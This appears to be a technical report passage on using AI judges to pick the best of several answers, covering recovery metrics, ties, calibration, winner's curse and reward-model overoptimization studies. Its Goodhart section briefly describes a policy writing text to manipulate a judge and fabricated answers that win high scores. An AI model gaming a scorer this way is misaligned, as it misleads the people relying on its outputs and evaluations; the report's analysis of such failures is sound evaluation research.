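Landesberg measured how much this matters on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. Two answers came from the same Llama 3.3 70B set-up, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge, GPT-5 according to the paper, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random. The reference labels were stored scores between 0 and 1 and probably did not come from people (see "What the reference labels are" below).

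The main outcome is recovery:

recovery = (average label of the judge's picks − average label of random picks) / (average label of the best answers − average label of random picks).

Recovery is 100% for perfect selection, 0% for random selection, and negative when a judge does worse than random. In the three-answer example at the start of the report, the judge picked an answer worth 0.3 when the average was 0.6 and the best was 0.9, so recovery was −100%.

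The overall correlation on the benchmark was 0.47, which many teams would accept. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.30) and recovery was 21.0% (18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

The formula above explains the gap. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so the weight on the within-prompt term is √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.22. The judge's ability to rank answers to the same prompt therefore contributed 0.27 × 0.22 = 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. A judge that predicted equally well which prompts get good answers, but could not rank the answers to any one prompt, would still have had a correlation of about 0.41.

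On a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, labeled correct or incorrect, differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the label variance. The overall correlation (0.38) was then much closer to the within-prompt correlation (0.30), but recovery was still only 30%.

A simple model explains why recovery and the within-prompt correlation are similar here. Suppose that, within a prompt, scores and labels are both normally distributed, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. An answer with score S then has an expected label of ρ × S, so the expected label of the top-scored answer is ρ times the expected highest score. The expected highest score equals the expected highest label, because scores and labels have the same distribution. Recovery is the expected label of the top-scored answer divided by the expected highest label, so it equals ρ. The model predicts a recovery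 of 27% for the benchmark. The observed recovery is 6 points lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and to departures from the normal distribution.

The judge gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, though only 16% of those pairs had equal reference labels. It could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score. When the judge scored two answers differently, its order matched the labels' 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

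The results also depend on which candidate answers are included. The data include a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model wrote to be unhelpful. Adding it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was the same. A benchmark that mixes good answers with obviously bad ones can therefore make a judge seem better at choosing among good answers than it is.

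### Five judges, with and without calibration

Landesberg then ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
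| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

The overall correlation exceeds the within-prompt correlation for every judge, and recovery is within about 6 points of what the normal model predicts. The overall correlation puts the judges in the right order here, so it can help us choose between judges on the same set of answers, but we can't use it to predict how much a judge will gain over a random pick. None of the five is a 2026 model. Current judges may well rank better, but their overall correlation would overstate their ranking ability for the same reason.

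Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection starts to be worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The paper's other thresholds are less convincing. It says a correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, but the judge in the main benchmark had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%.

The five judges also provide a test of the invariance proof. Isotonic calibration can affect recovery only through the ties it creates, so we should expect a change close to zero. It raised the judges' overall correlation by about 23% on average and lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points.

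The within-prompt correlation rose by about 10%, even though isotonic calibration can't reverse the order of two answers. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and bending the scale can bring them closer. The within-prompt correlation can therefore rise even when the judge ranks answers no better, so recovery is the safer check on a recalibrated judge.

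A version that also used answer length could reorder answers. Recovery rose by 2.6 points, but agreement on the pairs that the scores separated fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg explains that length helps recovery by breaking ties but hurts agreement because it breaks them without regard to quality. This explanation is incomplete, because breaking ties by something unrelated to quality is no better than breaking them at random. The results make more sense if length breaks ties correctly a bit more than half the time. Suppose the judge is right on 71% of the pairs it separates by itself and length is right on 60% of the tied ones. The combined agreement rate falls below 71%, but the picks improve because 60% is better than chance. On the full benchmark, a more flexible model with such extra features cut agreement from 66.3% to 58.8%.

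### Asking the judge to compare two answers

If the ties arise because the judge rounds its scores, the judge may be able to distinguish between answers that it scores the same. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers by asking the judge directly which was better. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in choosing the better of two rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied but the reference labels differed. On these, the direct comparison nearly always gave a verdict, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy was 66.3% when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

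The absolute figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs contained one of the deliberately unhelpful answers. But both methods were tested on the same pairs, so the improvement is real on this dataset.

The result did not hold in a stricter test with four answers. With four answers, comparing every pair takes six calls (n(n − 1)/2 for n answers), while scoring each answer takes four. The table shows recovery for the two judges that Landesberg tried.

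| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as the separate scores and did worse. They also did worse in a simulation that limited them to the separate scores' token budget (last column).

These samples are small. When Landesberg estimated the main result from about 490 labelled prompts instead of 5,000, the interval was about 6 points either side. The width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 prompts would give roughly 13 points either side and 40 prompts about 21. The difference between two methods on the same prompts can usually be estimated more precisely, but the paper gives no interval for it. Six comparisons also did worse than four, which suggests that noise accounts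 for some of the gaps, since more information should not normally hurt.

In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, by contrast, ranking the four answers by the comparisons they won gave 51.3% recovery, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. However, almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. Anyone choosing between the two formats should test both on their own answers.

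Scoring each answer several times and averaging also breaks many ties. On 500 prompts, using five scores per answer cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring each answer once, then rescoring the top two only when they were close, achieved 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

### What the reference labels are

The comparisons so far have probably been between judges and GPT-5, rather than between judges and people. Landesberg takes the main benchmark's stored labels as given and doesn't say who or what produced them. They come from an earlier evaluation pipeline. Landesberg and Narayan describe what looks like the same data, with Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of answers, and their labels are GPT-5 scores.

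Landesberg also names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge. If both descriptions are right, the headline result compares GPT-5 with itself, and the 21% partly measures how inconsistently one model scores the same text on two occasions. But GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 in the five-judge comparison, and GPT-5 recovered 79.8% in the strict test, so it would be strange if two sets of GPT-5 scores had a correlation of only 0.47. The judge scores in the main benchmark may have come from GPT-4.1-nano, the much cheaper judge in the earlier paper, but this is a guess.

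| Result | Sample | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Main best-of-4 result | 5,000 prompts | Stored scores, apparently from GPT-5 |
| Direct comparison of two answers | 7,000 pairs | Apparently the same stored scores |
| Five judges and their calibration | 500 prompts | Not restated; probably the same stored scores |
| Strict best-of-4 test | 100 and 40 prompts | Not restated |
| Four fresh answers from one model | 24 prompts | GPT-5.2 |
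| Mathematics problems | 512 problems | Whether the answer is correct |

Splitting scores into prompt averages and deviations is algebra and works with any labels, but the measured results depend on which labels are used. GPT-5.2 may lead the five-judge comparison partly because it is related to the model that wrote the labels. None of the main figures measures how well the judges would pick the answers that people prefer. The mathematics result has the most trustworthy labels, but it covers only one kind of task.

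The smallest test is the closest to typical use, where the candidates usually come from one model sampled several times and so resemble each other more than answers from different systems do. Landesberg drew four answers from Llama 3.3-70B for each of 24 prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini judge them. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. By the rough scaling above, 24 prompts give an interval of more than 25 percentage points either side, so the true recovery could be zero or the 29% that the normal model predicts.

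The paper is a single-author preprint that involved no model training. Its argument that weak within-prompt ranking would also weaken reinforcement learning is plausible but rests on analogy.

### Human labels show the same gap for single verdicts

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* compared an AI judge's pass/fail verdicts with a human consensus, but did not test rankings. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, graded 200 answers from each of two video question-answering benchmarks. When half the worked examples in its prompt said "yes" and half said "no", its pass rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. Checking only that average would not have revealed that 59 to 82 of the 200 verdicts were wrong, depending on the examples and the benchmark. In the worst case, the judge wrongly passed 40 answers and wrongly failed 42, so the errors almost cancelled out in the pass rate.

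When the examples tilted towards "yes", which inflated the pass rate, the judge got 73 verdicts wrong on one benchmark and 65 on the other. With the balanced prompts, it got 69 and 82 wrong on the first benchmark and 59 and 74 on the second. Balancing the examples therefore changed the direction of the errors but hardly changed their number. Cohen's kappa between the judge and humans ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 across the prompts, compared with about 0.69 between the two annotators.

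The study tested one small judge and only one set of examples tilted towards "yes". An AI model settled the roughly 15% of cases where the annotators disagreed. Each question had a single answer, so the study can't measure ranking directly. A pass/fail judge is also limited in selection because it cannot separate two answers that both pass.

### Improving the individual scores

A judge can rank answers better only if its scores change, and changing its instructions can help. Soumik compared several judging procedures on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, in which people had chosen between two answers to the same question. The most effective procedure asked the judge to reason step by step and grade five criteria before giving a verdict. It then repeated the comparison with the answers swapped and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude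 Sonnet 4, to 69.5%, and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the improvement may not help with selection, because Soumik counts a tie as correct if people also called the pair a tie. A procedure that declares more ties can therefore agree with people more often without getting better at picking a winner. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help either: when Landesberg asked the judge to reason this way before giving a single 0–100 score, accuracy on 300 prompts fell from 39% to 35%.

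*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) corrects the scores of a panel of judges in four steps, without needing a human label for each answer.

1. Rewrite some answers so that only a surface feature changes, such as the formatting or the length, while the content stays the same.
2. Have every judge score both versions, and record how much each judge's score moves.
3. Shrink the panel's scores along the directions that moved most.
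4. Choose a weight for each judge so that the weighted sum still varies a lot between answers but moves little when only the surface changes.

Suppose an extra point of quality raises the scores of judges A and B by 1 each, while markdown raises A's score by 2 and B's by 1. The average of the two judges adds 1.5 for markdown. The combination 2B − A adds 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 for markdown and still rises by 2 − 1 = 1 for a point of quality. We can measure these effects with the paired rewrites. From ordinary scores alone, we can see that the judges' scores tend to rise and fall together, but not whether quality or formatting is the cause. Shin and Sala prove this for a simple model with one quality factor and one surface factor. CARE, the earlier method that models shared causes of error, has to rely on assumptions about the structure of the scores instead of paired rewrites.

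The final score is always a fixed weighted sum of the judges' scores, so the method needs more than one judge. With a single judge, the third step multiplies every score by the same number, which leaves the order unchanged, as the proof at the start of this section shows.

Shin and Sala tested panels of 11 or 20 small open models as judges on 12 datasets. Their method matched human votes on Chatbot Arena 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best existing way of combining the same judges. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, it was right on 65.8% of items, up from 60.5%. Across the six datasets with binary or preference labels, it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.2 points, although CARE did slightly better on one of them, CivilComments.

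These are useful gains, but a panel that disagrees with voters on 35% of pairs is still a weak selector. The largest judge had 14 billion parameters, so we don't know whether stronger judges would benefit as much. The method also needs a labelled validation set to determine which kinds of rewrite to use and how strongly to correct. It can only remove a bias that the rewrites trigger, so if every judge on the panel misses the same factual error, changing the formatting won't reveal it.

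### How to audit a judge for selection

The following audit adapts Landesberg's checklist.

1. **Draw prompts at random from real use.** Generate the answers exactly as the finished system will, with the same model, the same settings and the same number of answers per prompt. Don't add obviously bad answers. It may be tempting to label only the prompts where the judge seems unsure, but in Landesberg's tests the gap between the top two scores was no better a guide than random choice.

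2. **Have people label every answer to each prompt.** Labelling only the judge's pick would show how good the picks are, but not what a random or a perfect choice would have achieved. The graders shouldn't see the judge's scores. If possible, have a second person label the same answers independently.

3. **Run the judge in the format it will use.** Include any calibration, length correction or repeated scoring. If both separate scores and direct comparisons are affordable, test both on the same prompts.

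4. **Compute recovery.** Where several answers share the top score, use the average of their labels, which is what a random tie-break gives in expectation. Average the labels of the judge's picks, the random picks and the best answers over all prompts first, and put these three averages into the formula. Averaging a separate ratio for each prompt would give too much influence to prompts whose answers are nearly equal.

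5. **Find out why recovery is low, if it is.** Subtract each prompt's averages and compute the within-prompt correlation and the share of tied pairs. If there are many ties but the judge is usually right when it separates two answers, a finer format may help. If it is often wrong even then, a different judge or better instructions are more promising.

6. **Calculate the uncertainty by prompt.** Resample whole prompts with their answers, recompute recovery each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. Treating the answers as independent would usually give the wrong interval. Going by Landesberg's figures, about 500 prompts give an interval of 6 points either side, and 100 prompts about 13, enough to tell a good selector from a useless one but not to choose between two similar judges.

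7. **Allow for errors in the human labels.** The answer with the highest label is partly the one whose grader was generous, so the average label of the "best" answers is too high and recovery looks too low. With two labels per answer, we can pick the best answer by the first label and average the second labels of those picks. This average errs on the low side, because the first label doesn't always find the best answer. The true value lies between the two, as long as the graders' errors are independent and average zero.

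8. **Report the gain in label points as well as the percentage.** If random picks average 0.70 and perfect picks average 0.72, a recovery of 80% is worth only 0.016 points per prompt, which may not justify generating and judging the extra answers.

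## Picking the best of n answers by judge score

An AI judge can have a mean error of zero across all answers and still overrate the ones that best-of-n returns. A positive error raises an answer's score, so choosing the highest score favours answers with positive errors. PPI on a random sample of answers would not correct this, because it adjusts for the mean error, which is already zero.

### How selection turns random error into bias

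Suppose the quality Y of answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is S = Y + e, where the error e is independent of Y and has the same distribution. We draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score.

1. The variance of S is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. Let m_n be the expected highest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The top score then has an expected value of √2 × m_n.
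2. Take an answer with score s. Its quality and its error add up to s and have the same distribution, so by symmetry each has an expected value of s/2. Knowing that s beat the other scores adds no further information about how s divides.
3. The expected quality of the top-scored answer is therefore √2 × m_n/2 = m_n/√2, and its expected error is the same.

| Answers drawn (n) | Expected score of the pick | Expected quality | Expected error |
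|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Selection improves the answers, but half of the apparent improvement is error. We need human labels on a random sample of the picks to correct their average score.

The same derivation works for other variances. If quality has variance σ_Y² and error has variance σ_e², the expected quality of an answer with score s is

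s × σ_Y² / (σ_Y² + σ_e²).

The expected top score is m_n × √(σ_Y² + σ_e²), so the expected quality of the pick is

m_n × σ_Y × [σ_Y / √(σ_Y² + σ_e²)].

The factor in square brackets is the within-prompt correlation ρ, because the covariance of S and Y is σ_Y². The earlier result that recovery equals ρ in the normal model therefore holds for every n. Drawing more answers raises the gain from selection, but selecting by judge score still recovers the same share of the possible gain.

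A better judge can therefore help more than many extra answers. With ρ = 0.27, as in Landesberg's main benchmark, the highest-scored of 100 answers would be 0.68 standard deviations above average quality. Four answers would be enough to reach 0.73 with ρ = 0.71, as in the table.

### The winner's curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same effect when one decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value. With three options of equal true value and estimation errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

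The overstatement shrinks when the options really differ, because the best option can then win without a lucky error. It shrinks more slowly than first reported, however. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the expected overstatement from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart. At three units apart, it is 0.07. The curse is therefore worst when the candidates are nearly equal, as several samples from one model often are.

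Their Bayesian remedy starts from what we know about the typical option and pulls each estimate towards it, more strongly the noisier the estimate is. In the normal model, this means multiplying the score by σ_Y²/(σ_Y² + σ_e²), which is 0.5 in the table. The best of four then has an expected adjusted score of 0.73, which equals its expected quality. The factor doesn't depend on n, so if the model is right, the adjusted score is right on average for any n.

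If the judge is equally noisy on every answer, this adjustment fixes the overstatement but leaves the choice unchanged, because it multiplies every score by the same positive factor. It can change the choice when the noise differs between answers. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 1.2 with an error variance of 0.5. With a quality variance of 1, the adjusted scores are 2.0/4 = 0.5 and 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so we pick the second answer. This requires knowing which answers the judge scores more noisily. Scoring each answer several times and measuring the spread only partly shows this, because the spread doesn't reflect errors that the judge repeats every time.

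### Four types of Goodhart effect

The winner's curse is the mildest form of the Goodhart effect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies them to reward models, and they also apply to AI judges.

| Type | Why a higher score stops meaning higher quality | Example |
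|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, so selecting on it partly selects noise | The normal model above |
| Extremal | The score tracks quality on ordinary answers but not on the unusual ones that selection finds | Detail helps up to a point, and the judge keeps rewarding it beyond that point |
| Causal | A feature goes along with quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, so the judge also rewards padding |
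| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the score | The model writes text meant to persuade the judge |

Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed regressional error can't make quality fall, because expected quality in the formula above always increases with the score. If quality drops as n grows, either the errors have a different distribution or another type of Goodhart effect is present.

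### When quality keeps rising, stalls or drops

With independent normal errors, the selected answer's quality keeps rising with n, but slowly, because m_n grows roughly like √(2 log n). This depends on how rare very large errors are. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values that exceed 4 standard deviations also exceed 5. A very high score is therefore most likely to come from a fairly good answer with a fairly large error, because an extremely good answer or an extremely large error would be much rarer.

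Now suppose large errors have a heavy tail, so that the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for large x. Of the errors above 4, 64% are also above 5, and of those above 40, 95% are also above 41. A very high score now most likely comes from a very large error on an ordinary answer. If quality is still normal with standard deviation 1, answers that score at least 10 have an expected quality of about 0.2, and answers that score at least 100 have about 0.02. *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) shows that in such cases, as selection gets stronger, quality first rises and then returns to the average.

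Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both results for a rule that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold, in the limit as the threshold goes to infinity. Best-of-n behaves similarly when n is large. Both theorems assume that error is independent of quality.

- If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has a finite mean and no upper limit, then expected quality grows without limit.
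- If the error is heavy-tailed (technically, subexponential) and its tail is heavier than the tail of quality by a sufficient margin, then expected quality returns to its starting average.

They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The models are old and small, and neither is a prompted AI judge.

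A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't be off by more than 9, so its errors have no heavy tail in the strict sense. But with enough answers, several will get the top score of 10, and best-of-n will pick among them at random. Quality then levels off at the average quality of the answers that the judge scores 10. We can measure this limit by having people label a random sample of these answers for each prompt.

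Heavy-tailed error in the judge's scores can eliminate the whole gain from selection, but it can't make the picks worse than random ones unless the error depends on quality. If two answers have the same distribution of errors, the better one is at least as likely to get the higher score.

The simplest case is an error that rises steadily as quality falls: e = −kY + Z, where Z is independent noise with standard deviation 1. The score is then S = (1 − k)Y + Z, and the pick's expected quality is

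m_n × (1 − k) / √((1 − k)² + 1).

For k = 0.5, the best of 16 has an expected quality of 0.79, compared with 1.25 for independent error. For k = 1, quality and error cancel in the score, so selecting by score is no better than picking at random. For k = 1.5, the judge tends to give worse answers higher scores, and the best of 16 has an expected quality of −0.79.

In Landesberg's benchmark, when an answer's reference label was 10 points above its prompt's average, the judge's score was on average only 1.8 points above the judge's average for that prompt. This gives k = 0.82, so the judge underrated the better answers and overrated the worse ones, but selection still helped. Together with the within-prompt correlation of 0.27, this value of k implies that a 10-point lead in judge score predicted a lead of only about 4 points in the reference label.

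If k is constant, the effect has the same direction at every n. But quality can rise and then drop as n grows if the judge works well on most answers and fails badly on a few. Suppose 99% of answers follow the normal model, and the other 1% contain a convincing fabrication, such as a fake citation. These fabricated answers have a quality of −2 but a score of 6, so they almost always get picked when they are present.

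| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of at least one fake | Expected quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 11 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.62 |

The quality of the chosen answer peaks at an n of about 11 and eventually falls to −2 as n grows. A conventional audit could easily miss this decline because the mean judge error over all answers is only 0.08, and a random sample of 100 human-labelled answers has a 37% chance of containing no fakes.

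Selection can also suffer when the judge's errors are smaller on the best answers. A comment under the post by Thomas and Kwa describes a judge that is exact on very good and very bad answers but noisy in between. Quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the judge's error has standard deviation 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. As the score threshold rises, the expected quality of the answers above it tends to 1, not to 0 as the commenter thinks. The highest scores come almost entirely from the middle range, and mostly from its upper edge, where a slightly smaller error is enough to reach the threshold. So quality rises and then stalls. It would keep rising if the judge were just as noisy on the best answers, because some of them would also get large positive errors.

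### The 2022 scaling curves

Gao and colleagues used reward models to measure the rise and fall of quality. Human labels at this scale would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They had it compare pairs of answers from a GPT-3-type policy, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized answers for the proxy score alone and tracked how the gold score changed.

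They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which has a simple formula for best-of-n. Let u be an answer's rank in the starting policy's score distribution, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For a random answer, every u is equally likely. For the top of n, the density of u is n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)) over the picks. Since log u averages −1/n for the top of n, this gives

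KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 60,000. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. If the judge gives many tied scores, the divergence is smaller, and if it gives every answer the same score, the divergence is zero.

With d = √KL and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

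best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but its formula doesn't hold very close to d = 0, where the slope would be infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

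The normal model explains the first term. Dividing m_n by d gives 1.29 for n = 4, 1.30 for n = 16 and 1.32 for n = 100, so with purely random error, quality would rise almost in a straight line with d. According to Gao and colleagues, regressional error explains how far α falls below the proxy's own slope, and extremal error explains most of β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

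Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers it picked a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and from 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows with log n. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty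 had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the curve to predict the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, and α and β stay the same in each, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. Retraining would then reduce extremal error but not regressional error. They didn't test this prediction.

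The study's main weakness is that no people took part in the measurements. The gold model and the proxies are the same kind of model, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### The 2026 re-examination

The earlier study didn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain in quality is about

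σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Each limit has an intuitive explanation. Moving the average of a normal distribution up by δ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of δ²/2, so a KL limit of K allows a shift of at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even if we knew which of these was best, it would on average be no more than about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean, and the data contain no information about the quality of any other response. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a selection method that come within a constant factor of this limit, even when the comparisons are noisy.

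They conclude that K should be close to log(pM). A smaller K gives up some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks over-optimization. The theory predicts a plateau rather than a drop because its proxy is the exact expected quality given the data, which never overrates the picks on average. A real reward model falls short of this ideal, so its gold scores can decline.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n.

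With noise-free labels, a curve of the form a + b × √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. With noisy labels, in which about a third of the comparisons were reversed, it explained 95% to 96%. Curves based on M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M fitted about as well as √(log M): slightly worse without noise (0.990 compared with 0.992) and slightly better with noise. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over the tested range. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M in the noise-free tests.

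This is good evidence that more data raises the peak very slowly, but the advice about K is harder to use. For best-of-n, K = log(pM) corresponds to n of about 2.7 × pM. With M = 300,000 comparisons, that is about 815,000 answers if p = 1 and 815 if p = 0.001. The experiments don't measure p, so we can't tell from them which is closer. A prompted AI judge has no M, so the rule applies only to scorers trained on comparisons.

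The study also didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning. Instead, it reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers, making each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its proxy score. This is the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, though actual training may not reach it. The same law fitted the reweighted results about equally well. As in the 2022 study, a model provided the gold scores. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

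### Choosing n

The fitted best-of-n curve is flat near its peak, so there is usually little reason to go all the way there. Moving half the distance d to the peak gives 75% of the peak gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 answers, while d = 1 takes about six. Going past the peak to 1,000 answers still gives 95% of the peak gain in this example, but it requires about seven times as many answers as the peak. Results on an individual prompt can be far worse than the average curve.

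Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze the worst case. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy has two parts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

R × C/n + ε × √n.

R is the highest possible quality score, and ε² is the judge's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers. C measures how rarely the starting policy produces what the better policy would. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, and the starting policy gives it 1 time in 50, C is 50.

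The first part falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second part comes from judge error. An answer can win only if it is among the n drawn, so best-of-n returns it at most n times as often as the starting policy would. The mean squared error of the picks is therefore at most n × ε², and their mean error is at most ε × √n. In the normal model, the bound on mean error is 10 at n = 100, while the actual mean error is 1.77. In the example with fake citations, the bound is 12.8 and the actual mean error is 5.7. So the bound is very loose for random noise but closer for rare, severe errors.

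The n that minimizes the bound is proportional to (R × C/ε)^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. Halving the judge's error therefore increases this n by a factor of about 1.6. We rarely know C, and the best n may differ from prompt to prompt, so the formula is more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower n than for calculating it.

We can choose n with human labels. We draw 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, find the judge's pick among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64, and have people label those picks, which takes at most three labels per prompt. We then choose the smallest n whose average label is close to the highest. If several values of n do about equally well, the highest average is partly luck, which is the winner's curse again, so we should report how the chosen n performs on new prompts.

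### Cautious selection rules

In best-of-n, n determines both how many answers are searched and how much the choice relies on the judge's scores. Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism rule controls that reliance with a separate caution setting (b below).

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (S − λ)/b) over these answers is 1.
3. Give each answer the weight max(0, (S − λ)/b). Answers below the cut-off get zero, and the others get more weight the further they are above it.
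4. Draw new answers one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first accepted answer, or a random one if none of the n new answers passes.

The three answers from the start of the report show the effect of b. The judge scored them 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, but their human labels were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. We treat them as the only possible answers, each equally likely.

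| Caution (b) | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 33% | 27% | 40% | 0.58 |

With little caution, the rule picks C every time, as best-of-n does. As caution increases, it approaches random choice, which would give 0.60. Caution therefore limits the damage here, but it can't correct a bad ranking. Subtracting PPI's correction from every score would make no difference, because λ would fall by the same amount. Rescaling the scores does matter, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving b.

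Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right b, the worst-case shortfall is of the order of ε × √C, and that no selection rule can guarantee a better order. For a fixed b, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, so increasing n doesn't weaken it. In one test, on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the cautious rule didn't show this decline.

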